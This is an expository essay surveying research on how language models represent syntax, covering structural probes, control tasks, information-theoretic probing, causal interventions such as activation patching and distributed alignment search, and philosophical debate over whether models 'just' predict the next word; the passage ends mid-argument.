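Describing how a sentence fits together takes more than a label on each word. Linguists often use a dependency tree, in which every word except the main one depends on another word. Under Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, "The keys to the cabinet rust" has five links: "keys" depends on "rust", "The" and "cabinet" depend on "keys", and "to" and "the" depend on "cabinet". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" and "rust" are one link apart, although three words separate them in the sentence. "Cabinet" is right next to "rust" but two links away, because the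 path runs through "keys".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the geometry of activations. Their structural probe is a matrix B, and the distance it predicts between words i and j is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activation vectors of the two words. Training chooses one B for all sentences, so that the average gap between these predictions and the true tree distances is as small as possible.

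Hewitt and Manning squared the length because that worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason it should. Suppose B puts "keys" at the origin, "rust" at (1, 0, 0), "cabinet" at (0, 1, 0) and "The" at (0, 0, 1). The three outer words then have a squared distance of 1 from "keys" and 2 from each other, as in the tree. Unsquared distances cannot match the tree, because two points that are 1 away from "keys" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another.

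To get a tree from the predictions, one links all the words so that the total predicted distance is as small as possible. The score is the percentage of true links that this tree contains, ignoring their direction. On newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus parsed by linguists, the original probes scored 82.5% on the best layer of BERT-large, 79.8% on the smaller BERT-base and 77.0% on ELMo, an LSTM model from 2018. Linking each word to the next one scored 48.9%. A more demanding baseline, which passed ELMo's word vectors through an LSTM layer with random weights, scored 59.8%, so about 17 points of ELMo's score depended on what the network had learned. The matrix B needed no more than 64 to 128 rows, although the activation vectors had 768 or 1,024 entries, which suggests that the tree takes up a small part of the space.

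In the Stanford scheme that Hewitt and Manning used, "cabinet" instead depends on "to", which depends on "keys", so "cabinet" is three steps from "rust". A probe trained on one scheme produces trees close to that scheme's, so what it finds partly reflects a linguist's convention.

### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

Since a probe is trained on labels, a high score might mean that the activations encode grammar, or only that the probe learned grammar from its labels. Information theory sharpens the worry. The model computes its activations h from the sentence s, so they cannot hold more information about the tree T than the sentence does:

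I(T; h) ≤ I(T; s)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If we allowed probes of unlimited power, activations that merely preserved the words would do as well as any others.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the model. For parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a tag at random, so that "keys" might always count as an adverb and "cabinet" always as a preposition. A language model has no reason to encode these tags. The probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. For dependency links, the control task attached each word at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.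 These are results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe and task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, parts of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, parts of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear, dependency links | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, dependency links | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe scores pairs of words using a single matrix. Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. On dependency links, the probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the random task than on the real one. Its 92.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, but it doesn't prove that the grammar came from the probe, which may not have needed to memorise even if it could.

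Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, and that this alone could explain its higher accuracy.

Keeping probes simple is the usual response, but it is hard to say how simple is simple enough. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made the effort of learning part of the score. Imagine a sender who has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and can use a probe to compress them. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.97,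 that label costs 0.04 bits. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely tags costs 5.5 bits. But the receiver needs the probe too, so the full price is

(bits to describe the probe) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of word i. One way to calculate this puts a price on the probe's weights directly, and charges less for weights that need little precision. The other, the online code, never sends the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, the whole message is short.

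Encoding the real tags from ELMo's first layer took 96 kilobits with the online code, and encoding random tags took 515, although the probe's accuracy differed by only about six points. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), presumably because a random tag depends on the word alone while a real one also depends on context. The real tags still took fewer kilobits, 173 against 302. The two ways of calculating message length agreed closely, and the results changed little across ten probe designs.

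This is a good answer to the objection that probes only memorise. It measures how easily a probe of a given family can extract the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) interprets probing the same way, citing a 2020 argument by Pimentel and colleagues that probes estimate accessible information and that choosing a simple probe does not by itself justify conclusions about the model.

### What structural probes respond to

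A probe could score 80% overall because it handles most constructions or because many links are between neighbouring words and easy to find. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, constructed sentences to separate these possibilities and tested probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Some sentences had adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". At a distance of three words, accuracy on the subject-verb link fell by 40 percentage points. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb both to its subject, "keys", and incorrectly to the nearer noun, "cabinet".

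Earlier examples looked better. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post introducing the method, shows trees from BERT-large in which the subject and verb stay close as more nouns come between them, though some other links are wrong. BERT uses context from both sides of a word, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the false link affects this kind of model less.

The probes still recovered trees far better than a simple rule based on word order. They also did about as well on words to which the model assigned low probability as on predictable ones, so they were probably not just linking words that often occur together. Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for why the probes do worse on words that are farther apart. Most links in the training trees join adjacent words, which biases the probe. The model may also encode syntax nonlinearly, in a way that no single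 matrix can capture, or it may get the structure wrong. The probe's errors look much the same in each case.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured how well probes recovered each of 42 grammatical relations in BERT and four other models. In BERT, probes recovered passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten", very well. They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency did not explain the difference, but the average distance between the two linked words, the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that the dependent word can attach to together accounted for 74% of the variation between relations.

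An abstract notion of "object of a verb" should not depend on how many different verbs there are, and Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of variety as a measure of how far language models fall short of abstraction. The effect may equally come from a limit of the probe, which has to fit every verb with the same matrix. Their results did not carry over to a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order. Corpus statistics on which words tend to share a sentence, without their order, therefore do not seem to be enough to produce this pattern.

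A probe can also find distinctions that are missing from the trees used to train it. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) examined English questions with a clause inside them and measured the predicted distance between the inner clause's subject and its verb. The training trees give this distance the same value whatever the type of clause. The probe's predictions, however, were shorter than in a baseline sentence when the inner clause had a finite verb, as in "she wrote", and longer when it had an infinitive, as in "her to write". All 13 models showed this pattern in most of their layers. Chen and Chin explain it with phase theory, a part of Chomskyan syntax that divides sentences into units built one at a time. Even if that explanation is wrong, the training distances could not have taught the probe this difference, so it must come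 from the activations.

### What 147 probing studies add up to

Studies use different models, probes and baselines, so the overall picture is hard to see from any one of them. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025. Of the 147 that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the rest reported mixed results or failure. Of the 56 that reported where probes worked best, most named the middle layers, usually as the easiest but not the only place to read syntax.

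Publication bias could have inflated the 85%, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge. The figure represents about 125 successes and 22 other outcomes. If researchers had published every success but only half of the other outcomes, the real success rate would be 74%. If they had published only one in five of the other outcomes, it would be about 53%. Probes would still often recover syntax at that rate, so the bias matters more for estimating how often they fail.

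The evidence is also concentrated on one language and one family of models. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Many of these studies are repeated measurements of a few similar networks from 2018 and 2019, so they are weaker evidence about current models than 147 independent tests would be.

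Probing results also fail to match how well models handle grammar. BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs, tests whether a model gives a higher probability to "Many girls insulted themselves" than to "Many girls insulted herself". The median model is right more than 85% of the time on the various kinds of agreement, but less than 75% of the time on quantifiers or on the conditions under which a pronoun can refer to a noun. Probing studies report success at similar rates for most phenomena, so a study seems about as likely to succeed on a feature that models handle badly as on one they handle well. However, the review recorded only whether each study succeeded, which would hide differences of degree.

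### Whether readable syntax predicts good grammar

If models used the trees that probes recover, we might expect models with more readable trees to do better on BLiMP. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, chose the best layer, and ran the probes on the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair. Then they fitted a straight line across the models:

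BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (probe score) + error

The structural probe's scores explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy, a relationship that was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). For a probe that predicts each word's syntactic head, the slope of accuracy against probe score was zero. On subject-verb agreement, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative, so models whose syntax trees the probe recovered more accurately did no better.

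In only one of the 13 phenomena, pairs like the one with "themselves", structural probe scores explained 27% of the variation. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because of a control probe, which they trained to recover how similar two words are according to GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. This similarity has nothing to do with sentence structure, but the control probe's scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, a few correlations will appear by chance.

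A sample of 32 models cannot rule out a moderate relationship. The structural probe's overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and a true correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with the data. The tests on individual sentences are more informative. For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the one link that should decide the judgment, such as the link from subject to verb. In three of the four sets, the probe's success matched the model's own in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses agree. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate for the pairs they judged correctly.

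Part of the mismatch may arise because 21 of the 32 models read from left to right. Such a model predicts the verb at "cabinet", before it has computed any activation at "rust", so a link that a probe finds between "keys" and "rust" cannot have influenced the choice of verb. That choice must depend on activations at "cabinet" or earlier, which a probe for complete trees is not designed to examine. The blog post on structural probes adds a similar caveat about its agreement examples, since the model has already seen the correct verb form.

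### Separating syntax from meaning

Besides asking whether syntax is readable, one can ask whether it is readable separately from what a sentence means. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied this in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. To isolate syntax, they averaged the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items" share theirs with "We must carefully observe the rules". The meanings differ, so they should roughly cancel out in the average and leave the common structure. To isolate meaning, they averaged a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed either component from the original sentence's vector X:

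X − (X · S / ‖S‖²) S

where S is the average in question. What remains is perpendicular to S, so a reading along that direction returns zero.

A linear probe identified a sentence's sequence of parts of speech 85% of the time. Removing the syntactic average reduced its accuracy to 10%. Removing the meaning average left accuracy at 85%, and removing the syntactic average of another, randomly chosen sequence reduced it only to 81%. The test for meaning measured how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. That rate fell from 85% to 66% without the meaning average and rose to 90% without the syntactic average.

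By these tests, syntax and meaning are largely separable. They appear less separable under another measure, which compares which sentences are each other's nearest neighbours. Removing meaning hardly affects syntactic similarity on this measure, but removing syntax weakens the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that word order carries part of the meaning, for example by showing which noun is the subject. Sentences with the same structure are similar at every layer, while paraphrases become similar only toward the middle of the network.

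The sentences had at most ten words, and a sequence of parts of speech only approximates a syntax tree. For example, "She opened the jar with a knife" has the same sequence as "She read the label on the bottle", but "with a knife" modifies the verb "opened", while "on the bottle" modifies the noun "label". Together, the two averages account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers.

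Acevedo and colleagues removed these components from stored activations and tested what other measurements could still find, but they did not let the model continue writing without the components. Nearly all decoding results have a similar limitation. A successful probe shows that information is present in a form this kind of probe can read, not that the model uses it. *Before the Choice* cites 2021 work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes were highly accurate on properties that the model did not need for its task. Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention, and only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed included one.

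## Experiments that change a model's internal state

In an intervention, researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output. For example, "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only in the subject's number. If some internal state represents that number, copying it from the plural sentence into the singular one should make the model continue with "are" instead of "is". Copying it the other way should make "is" more likely after "The keys to the cabinet".

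### Erasure, patching and distributed alignment search

Erasure removes a piece of information without replacing it. If a direction d encodes grammatical number, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along d, as Acevedo and colleagues did with their averages, but then run the remaining layers on the result. If the model stops preferring "are" after "keys", it was presumably using the information along d. Lasri and colleagues used erasure to show that BERT's last layers no longer depend on the number encoded at the noun.

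Erasure can overstate or understate how much a model relies on the erased information. The vector that remains may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so the model may do badly for reasons unrelated to number. The model may also hold a second copy of the information at another word, in which case the verb stays correct even though the model was using the erased copy.

Activation patching reduces the first problem by using values that the model itself produced. An experimenter runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The key to the cabinet" and replaces the activation at one position and layer with the saved one. If "are" becomes more probable than "is", the saved activation carried the subject's number and later layers used it. Repeating this for every position and layer shows where the model carries the number as it computes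 the verb. Patching at "key" should work in early layers, and patching at "cabinet" should work in later ones, after attention has moved the number there.

Patching exchanges a whole vector, so it shows where the number is but not which part of the vector holds it. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for that part. In its simplest form it exchanges a single direction. Let b be the activation from the singular sentence, s the activation from the plural one, and a a vector of length one. The exchange replaces b with

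b + (s · a − b · a) a

Suppose the singular sentence has the vector b = (1, −2), the plural sentence has s = (3, −1), and a = (0.6, 0.8). The readings along a are −1 for b and 1 for s, so the formula adds 2a to b and gives (2.2, −0.4). The new vector's reading along a is 1, the same as for s. Its reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 2, the same as for b.

The direction a starts out random, and the model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts a so that, after the exchange, the model gives a high probability to the verb that fits the other sentence. A probe is instead trained on labels, without using the model's output. It also yields a direction, which one can put into the same formula to see whether it has any effect.

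### Grammar tasks in CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of choosing the direction. They built 29 English tasks, nearly all by turning an existing set of grammar tests into templates. One template produces pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". For each task they learned directions from 400 examples and tested them on 100 others, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They measured the effect of an exchange as

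log [ p(is) / p(are) × p\*(are) / p\*(is) ]

where p is the model's probability before the exchange and p\* its probability afterwards. If "is" had 0.6 and "are" 0.1 before, and "are" has 0.5 and "is" 0.1 afterwards, the result is log(6 × 5), or 3.4. Zero means that the exchange left the balance between the two verbs where it was.

Since DAS trains on the very effect that it is then scored on, Arora and colleagues added a control like the random labels that Hewitt and Liang gave to probes. They replaced the two correct continuations with "dog" and "give". No model has a mechanism for continuing a singular subject with "dog" and a plural one with "give", so a method that produces this result has created the link itself. Selectivity is again the real result minus the control result. The averages for the 6.9-billion-weight model were:

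| Source of the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Exchanging the probe's direction had an effect of 3.42, which means it shifted the odds by a factor of about 30. The probe learned only from labels, so this is good evidence that linear probes often find something the model uses. The effect for DAS corresponds to a factor of about 21,000, but much of that came from the power of the method. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million weights.

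Arora and colleagues also followed information through a sentence. English allows "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but if "The" replaces "No", the sentence needs "some". In the fully trained one-billion-parameter model, information about the negation passed from the subject to "that" in the early layers, then to "has", and finally to "landed", where the model used it to predict "any". At step 1,000 of training, the effect appeared only at the start and end of this path. "Has" joined the path by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000. The model thus processed the same grammatical dependency differently at different stages of training, although its objective never changed.

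### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who the man liked", we understand "who" as the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb and objects normally come after. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. English has many of these filler-gap constructions, and linguists have long argued over how much structure they share.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, examined seven of them. For each, they paired a sentence that has a gap with a similar one that doesn't:

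| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
| Direct question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
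| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

The continuations in bold distinguish the two cases. (For the pseudo-cleft without a gap, the template contrasts "was" with "it".) Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to find a direction whose exchange turns one kind of continuation into the other, then tested it on constructions not used in the search. If the model handled each construction separately, a direction learned from questions should have little effect on clefts.

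They ran the search at each position from the filler onward and at every layer of Pythia 1.4B, and got similar results in two larger models. Directions learned from some constructions worked on others. In the single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger at every position than on two control tasks. The controls were subject-verb agreement and a contrast between verbs that take an object and verbs that don't, which gives the same choice between a full stop and "him" without any filler.

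The shared mechanism was less uniform than a grammatical rule. Even within one construction, a direction transferred better if both sentences were about people or both were about things. Standard accounts of English give no reason for "who" and "what" to differ in this way. Directions learned from sentences with one clause also transferred poorly to sentences with another clause in between, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked".

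Common constructions tended to pass their directions on to others, and rare ones tended to receive them. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that rare constructions occur too seldom in training for the model to develop a separate mechanism, so it reuses one from a similar common construction. If so, the network's organisation would depend on how often constructions appear in its training text. But the pattern is based on only seven constructions, and two of them don't fit it. Relative clauses are the most common but pass on little, and topicalisation is rare but receives little, although *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of the same constructions, gives topicalisation as an example of a receiver. Boguraev and colleagues explain both exceptions by how little these constructions resemble the others, which is reasonable, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

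### Grammatical features shared across languages

Plural nouns in Turkish and French look very different in writing. A model could encode the two plurals separately and still predict both languages well. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models do this, using Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages.

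They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's middle layer, and a separate linear probe for each combination of language and grammatical category, such as number in German. Then they estimated how much each dictionary item influenced each probe. Patching thousands of items one by one would be slow, so they used an approximation:

effect ≈ (slope of the probe's output with respect to the item) × (change in the item)

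For each probe, they kept the 32 most influential items. For a given category, up to half of these were the same across languages. One item was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark gender. When they deleted every item shared by at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those items lowered it to 64%, so this small set accounted for most of the drop.

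These figures show what the probes depend on, which could differ from what the model depends on. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that changed the model's output. While Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set one dictionary item to a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it seldom affected the other categories. For some categories, changing one item was not enough. The values also had to be larger than any that occur naturally, and some outputs degenerated. They also noticed that items with a strong influence on a probe did not always influence the model's output similarly.

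Graichen and colleagues describe a related result from Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who found an agreement mechanism in the model Gemma 2B. By pushing activations from Spanish sentences in the direction of English ones, they could flip the number of the Spanish verb. Features like these can't be stored pieces of text in one language, and the next-token objective doesn't require them. Brinkmann and colleagues' explanation is that one feature shared by many languages takes up fewer weights.

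### Too powerful and too limited

Arora and colleagues found that DAS has an effect even in a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about agreement or fillers, so it has no mechanism for DAS to find.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, because "key" and "keys" are different tokens, and the later layers ignore it. The second entry is zero for ordinary sentences, but a positive value would make the later layers favour "are". DAS can choose a = (0.71, 0.71). The singular sentence gives (−1, 0), the plural one gives (1, 0), and the exchange turns the first into (0, 1). The second entry is now positive, so the model writes "are". The exchange has linked an entry that carries number with an entry that affects the verb, although the two are not connected in the model. Makelov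 and colleagues warned of such illusions in 2024. Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and the dispute also depends on what counts as a cause.

If a search over straight directions is already too powerful, it could be restricted further, but it may also be too limited to find some features. A loop of weekdays needs at least a plane, and some features may have no linear form at all. For example, small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a list of symbols stored each symbol's position in the size of a vector, not in its direction. Loosening the search to catch such cases makes it even more powerful.

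*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved how much worse this problem gets. The paper treats a hypothesis about a network as an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "find whether the subject is singular or plural, then choose the verb". An alignment map converts a layer's activation into a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to the algorithm's variables. To test the hypothesis, researchers apply the map to the activations from two sentences, swap the numbers assigned to one variable, convert the result back, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The map in ordinary DAS is a rotation, but the paper allowed any reversible function.

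Their theorem is that such a map then exists for every algorithm that solves the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order and with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
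- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding in computer arithmetic. The third can fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

An algorithm for subject-verb agreement illustrates the idea of the proof. It checks whether the subject and the noun nearest the verb have the same grammatical number. If they do, it gives the verb the nearest noun's number, and otherwise the opposite number. This always produces the right verb form, but hardly anyone would propose it as an account of how a language model handles agreement.

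Each sentence has its own activation vector, so a map with no restrictions can identify the sentence from its vector, store "match" or "no match" in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the others. Suppose that coordinate is exchanged between "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets". The rest of the first sentence's information is now paired with "no match", a combination that no real sentence produces. The map can therefore be defined to convert this combination into any activation, including one that leads to "are", as the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. This construction does not depend on how the network computes the verb. The full proof repeats it layer by layer and checks that later exchanges don't interfere with earlier ones.

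Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Anna and Ben were at the bar. Ben gave the mango to", where the answer is "Anna". The hypothesised variable recorded the order in which the names appear. With flexible nonlinear maps, the network's answers matched the algorithm's predictions almost every time, even in Pythia models with random weights that could not do the task at all. The theorem does not cover these random models, because it assumes that the network can do the task. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps in the 410-million-weight model rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did. It was sometimes higher than the model's, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself.

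Testing the map on new sentences may help with this problem. The nonlinear map failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to learn it. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of sentences, but not that it can be found from a sample or that it will work on new sentences.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their reply on this point. Geiger is one of the developers of DAS. They accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Putnam and Searle that, on a loose enough definition of computing, physical systems carry out computations far too easily. Geiger and colleagues grant that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such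 algorithm explains the network. We usually want an explanation to let us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, and a map tailored to known inputs doesn't let us do that.

Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which a model judged whether a price lay between two numbers. Variables located with linear maps helped predict how well the model would do when the wording changed, for example from dollars to Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. This is a practical argument for linear maps, and a new discovery could overturn it. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models represent syntax partly nonlinearly, because probes improved when they could use curved boundaries. That evidence concerns what can be read from a model, so it doesn't directly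 contradict the claim about causal variables.

I think generalisation is the better of the two criteria, because it doesn't require knowing the geometry beforehand. The filler-gap result is stronger by that criterion than a high DAS score on a single construction, because the directions worked on constructions that the search had not used.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a strict search can find more than one explanation of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps, such as checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or checking separately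 whether only the first is true and whether only the second is.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by swapping neuron values. Both fitted the network perfectly, each in more than one place. The researchers also started from the network and searched for parts that could do the task alone. They found many, and the activations in each part were consistent with several interpretations of what its neurons computed. These explanations conflict because they name different intermediate steps or assign the same steps to different neurons.

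Banning nonlinear maps would not have removed the conflict, because the searches used groups of neurons instead. However, the networks were tiny, and the task has only four possible inputs. A hypothesis about agreement has to hold for thousands of different sentences, which should rule out many more competing hypotheses, though nobody can check this by listing all the candidates for a large model. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that works may be enough for predicting or controlling a model, but saying which grammatical states the model has requires a reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

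### Changing one example and following the effects

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, change a model's weights slightly by training it on a single altered example, then measure which other examples are affected. This method does not involve searching for a direction. If two sentences depend on the same representation, training on an altered version of one should also change how the model processes the other.

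For example, they train a model to prefer the made-up word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". The training loss is

L = log p(original word | context) − log p(altered word | context)

and lowering it makes "duck" less likely and "glam" more likely. Training usually takes one to five steps. They then check how far the preference for "glam" has spread to other sentences, such as ones about ducklings or about duck as a food, with the same kind of odds ratio that Arora and colleagues used. The method needs no labels and makes no assumption about directions or curves.

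Their first test concerned the ending -er, which forms nouns from verbs ("teacher") and comparatives from adjectives ("taller"). They trained RoBERTa-large on one word at a time, for instance replacing "taller" with "tall", and measured the effect on the other words across 98 sentences. They then scored how well the size of the effect separates pairs of the same type from pairs of different types, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trained model scored 0.89, and the same network with random weights scored 0.52. In the random network, changes spread mainly between words that shared a token, whatever their type. In the trained model, they spread within each type and hardly at all between the two.

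The second test reused the filler-gap sentences of Boguraev and colleagues with Pythia 1.4B. Rozner and Shain trained the model to continue "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop, then checked whether the continuation of "Who the man liked" had shifted from "was" towards "it". DAS needs both sentences in each pair for its exchange, but the new method trains only on the one with the gap, so the other can serve as a control. That control is a much closer comparison than subject-verb agreement, whose continuations, "is" and "are", have almost nothing in common with those of the filler-gap sentences.

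Up to about step 1,000 of the model's original training, an altered filler-gap sentence affected sentences with and without gaps to a similar degree. By step 2,000 the effect on sentences with gaps was clearly larger, and the difference kept growing. Using DAS, a quite different method, Arora and colleagues had also seen a filler-gap mechanism first appear around step 2,000 in the one-billion-weight Pythia model, which trained on the same text in the same order. The results differ for embedded clauses, where Rozner and Shain found substantial transfer between sentences with and without an extra clause.

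The single altered example did little other damage. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how poorly it predicts, rose only from 23.58 to 23.60. The method also takes far less compute than corpus ablation, which requires training a new model on edited text.

On the -er test, though, a simpler measure did slightly better. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activation vectors, scored 0.893 at RoBERTa-large's best layer, against 0.889 for the new method, and was ahead in all five models. The comparison favours cosine similarity because Rozner and Shain picked the best layer after seeing the scores, and at the last layer it reached only 0.66. Similar activations also don't show that the model uses what they have in common. The new method was weaker on words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "merrier", but on single-token words it beat cosine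 similarity's best layer in four of the five models.

A larger limitation is that the method never identifies an internal state. It can show that "teacher" and "singer" share something that "taller" lacks, but not which activations encode it, in what form, or how to change it to control the output. In that respect, it tells us less than a successful exchange would.

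## The philosophical arguments over "just next-word prediction"

Nearly every intervention described so far changed next-word probabilities. For example, exchanging a direction made "are" more likely and "is" less likely. Someone who thinks language models only predict words can accept these results, because they concern how a model arrives at its predictions. Philosophers disagree about how much the word "only" rules out.

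### Prediction and meaning

Shanahan defends a careful form of the reductive position. In a 2024 version of the paper, which Grzankowski and colleagues quote, Shanahan calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what these models do, and adds that it is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before. Shanahan does not deny that models have impressive abilities, so finding another one would not refute the position. Shanahan's position is about how we should describe a model: it returns likely continuations, and we should hesitate to add that it knows where Amsterdam is.

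Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because the training data contain only the form of language. This argument depends on the data rather than the task, so it would apply equally to a network that learned from text to put shuffled sentences back in order instead of predicting the next word.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) answers the argument from the task by pointing out that vectors learned through prediction also work well for translation, distinguishing word senses, and many other tasks that involve meaning. He answers the argument from the data by replying that statistical analysis often recovers variables that nobody recorded. For example, in some early vector models, "man" differs from "woman" in roughly the same direction and by the same distance as "king" differs from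 "queen". The vectors captured the contrast between masculine and feminine even though the training text had no labels for it.

Grindrod accepts that reference is harder. A model could learn that "queen" is feminine without any connection to actual queens. We can set this problem aside for grammar, because "the subject is plural" is a fact about the text itself. A model trained on form alone could therefore represent syntax even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning.

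### The argument from emergence

Van Dijk and colleagues direct their argument at Shanahan's claim about prediction, and say that it doesn't require models to "really" understand anything. One can set it out as follows:

1. The objective rewards a model only for predicting words. It does not explicitly reward hierarchical structure or semantic relations.
2. Trained models nevertheless represent both.
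3. These representations emerge as the model gets better at prediction.
4. Therefore, models represent their input in ways that do not reduce to their training data or objective.

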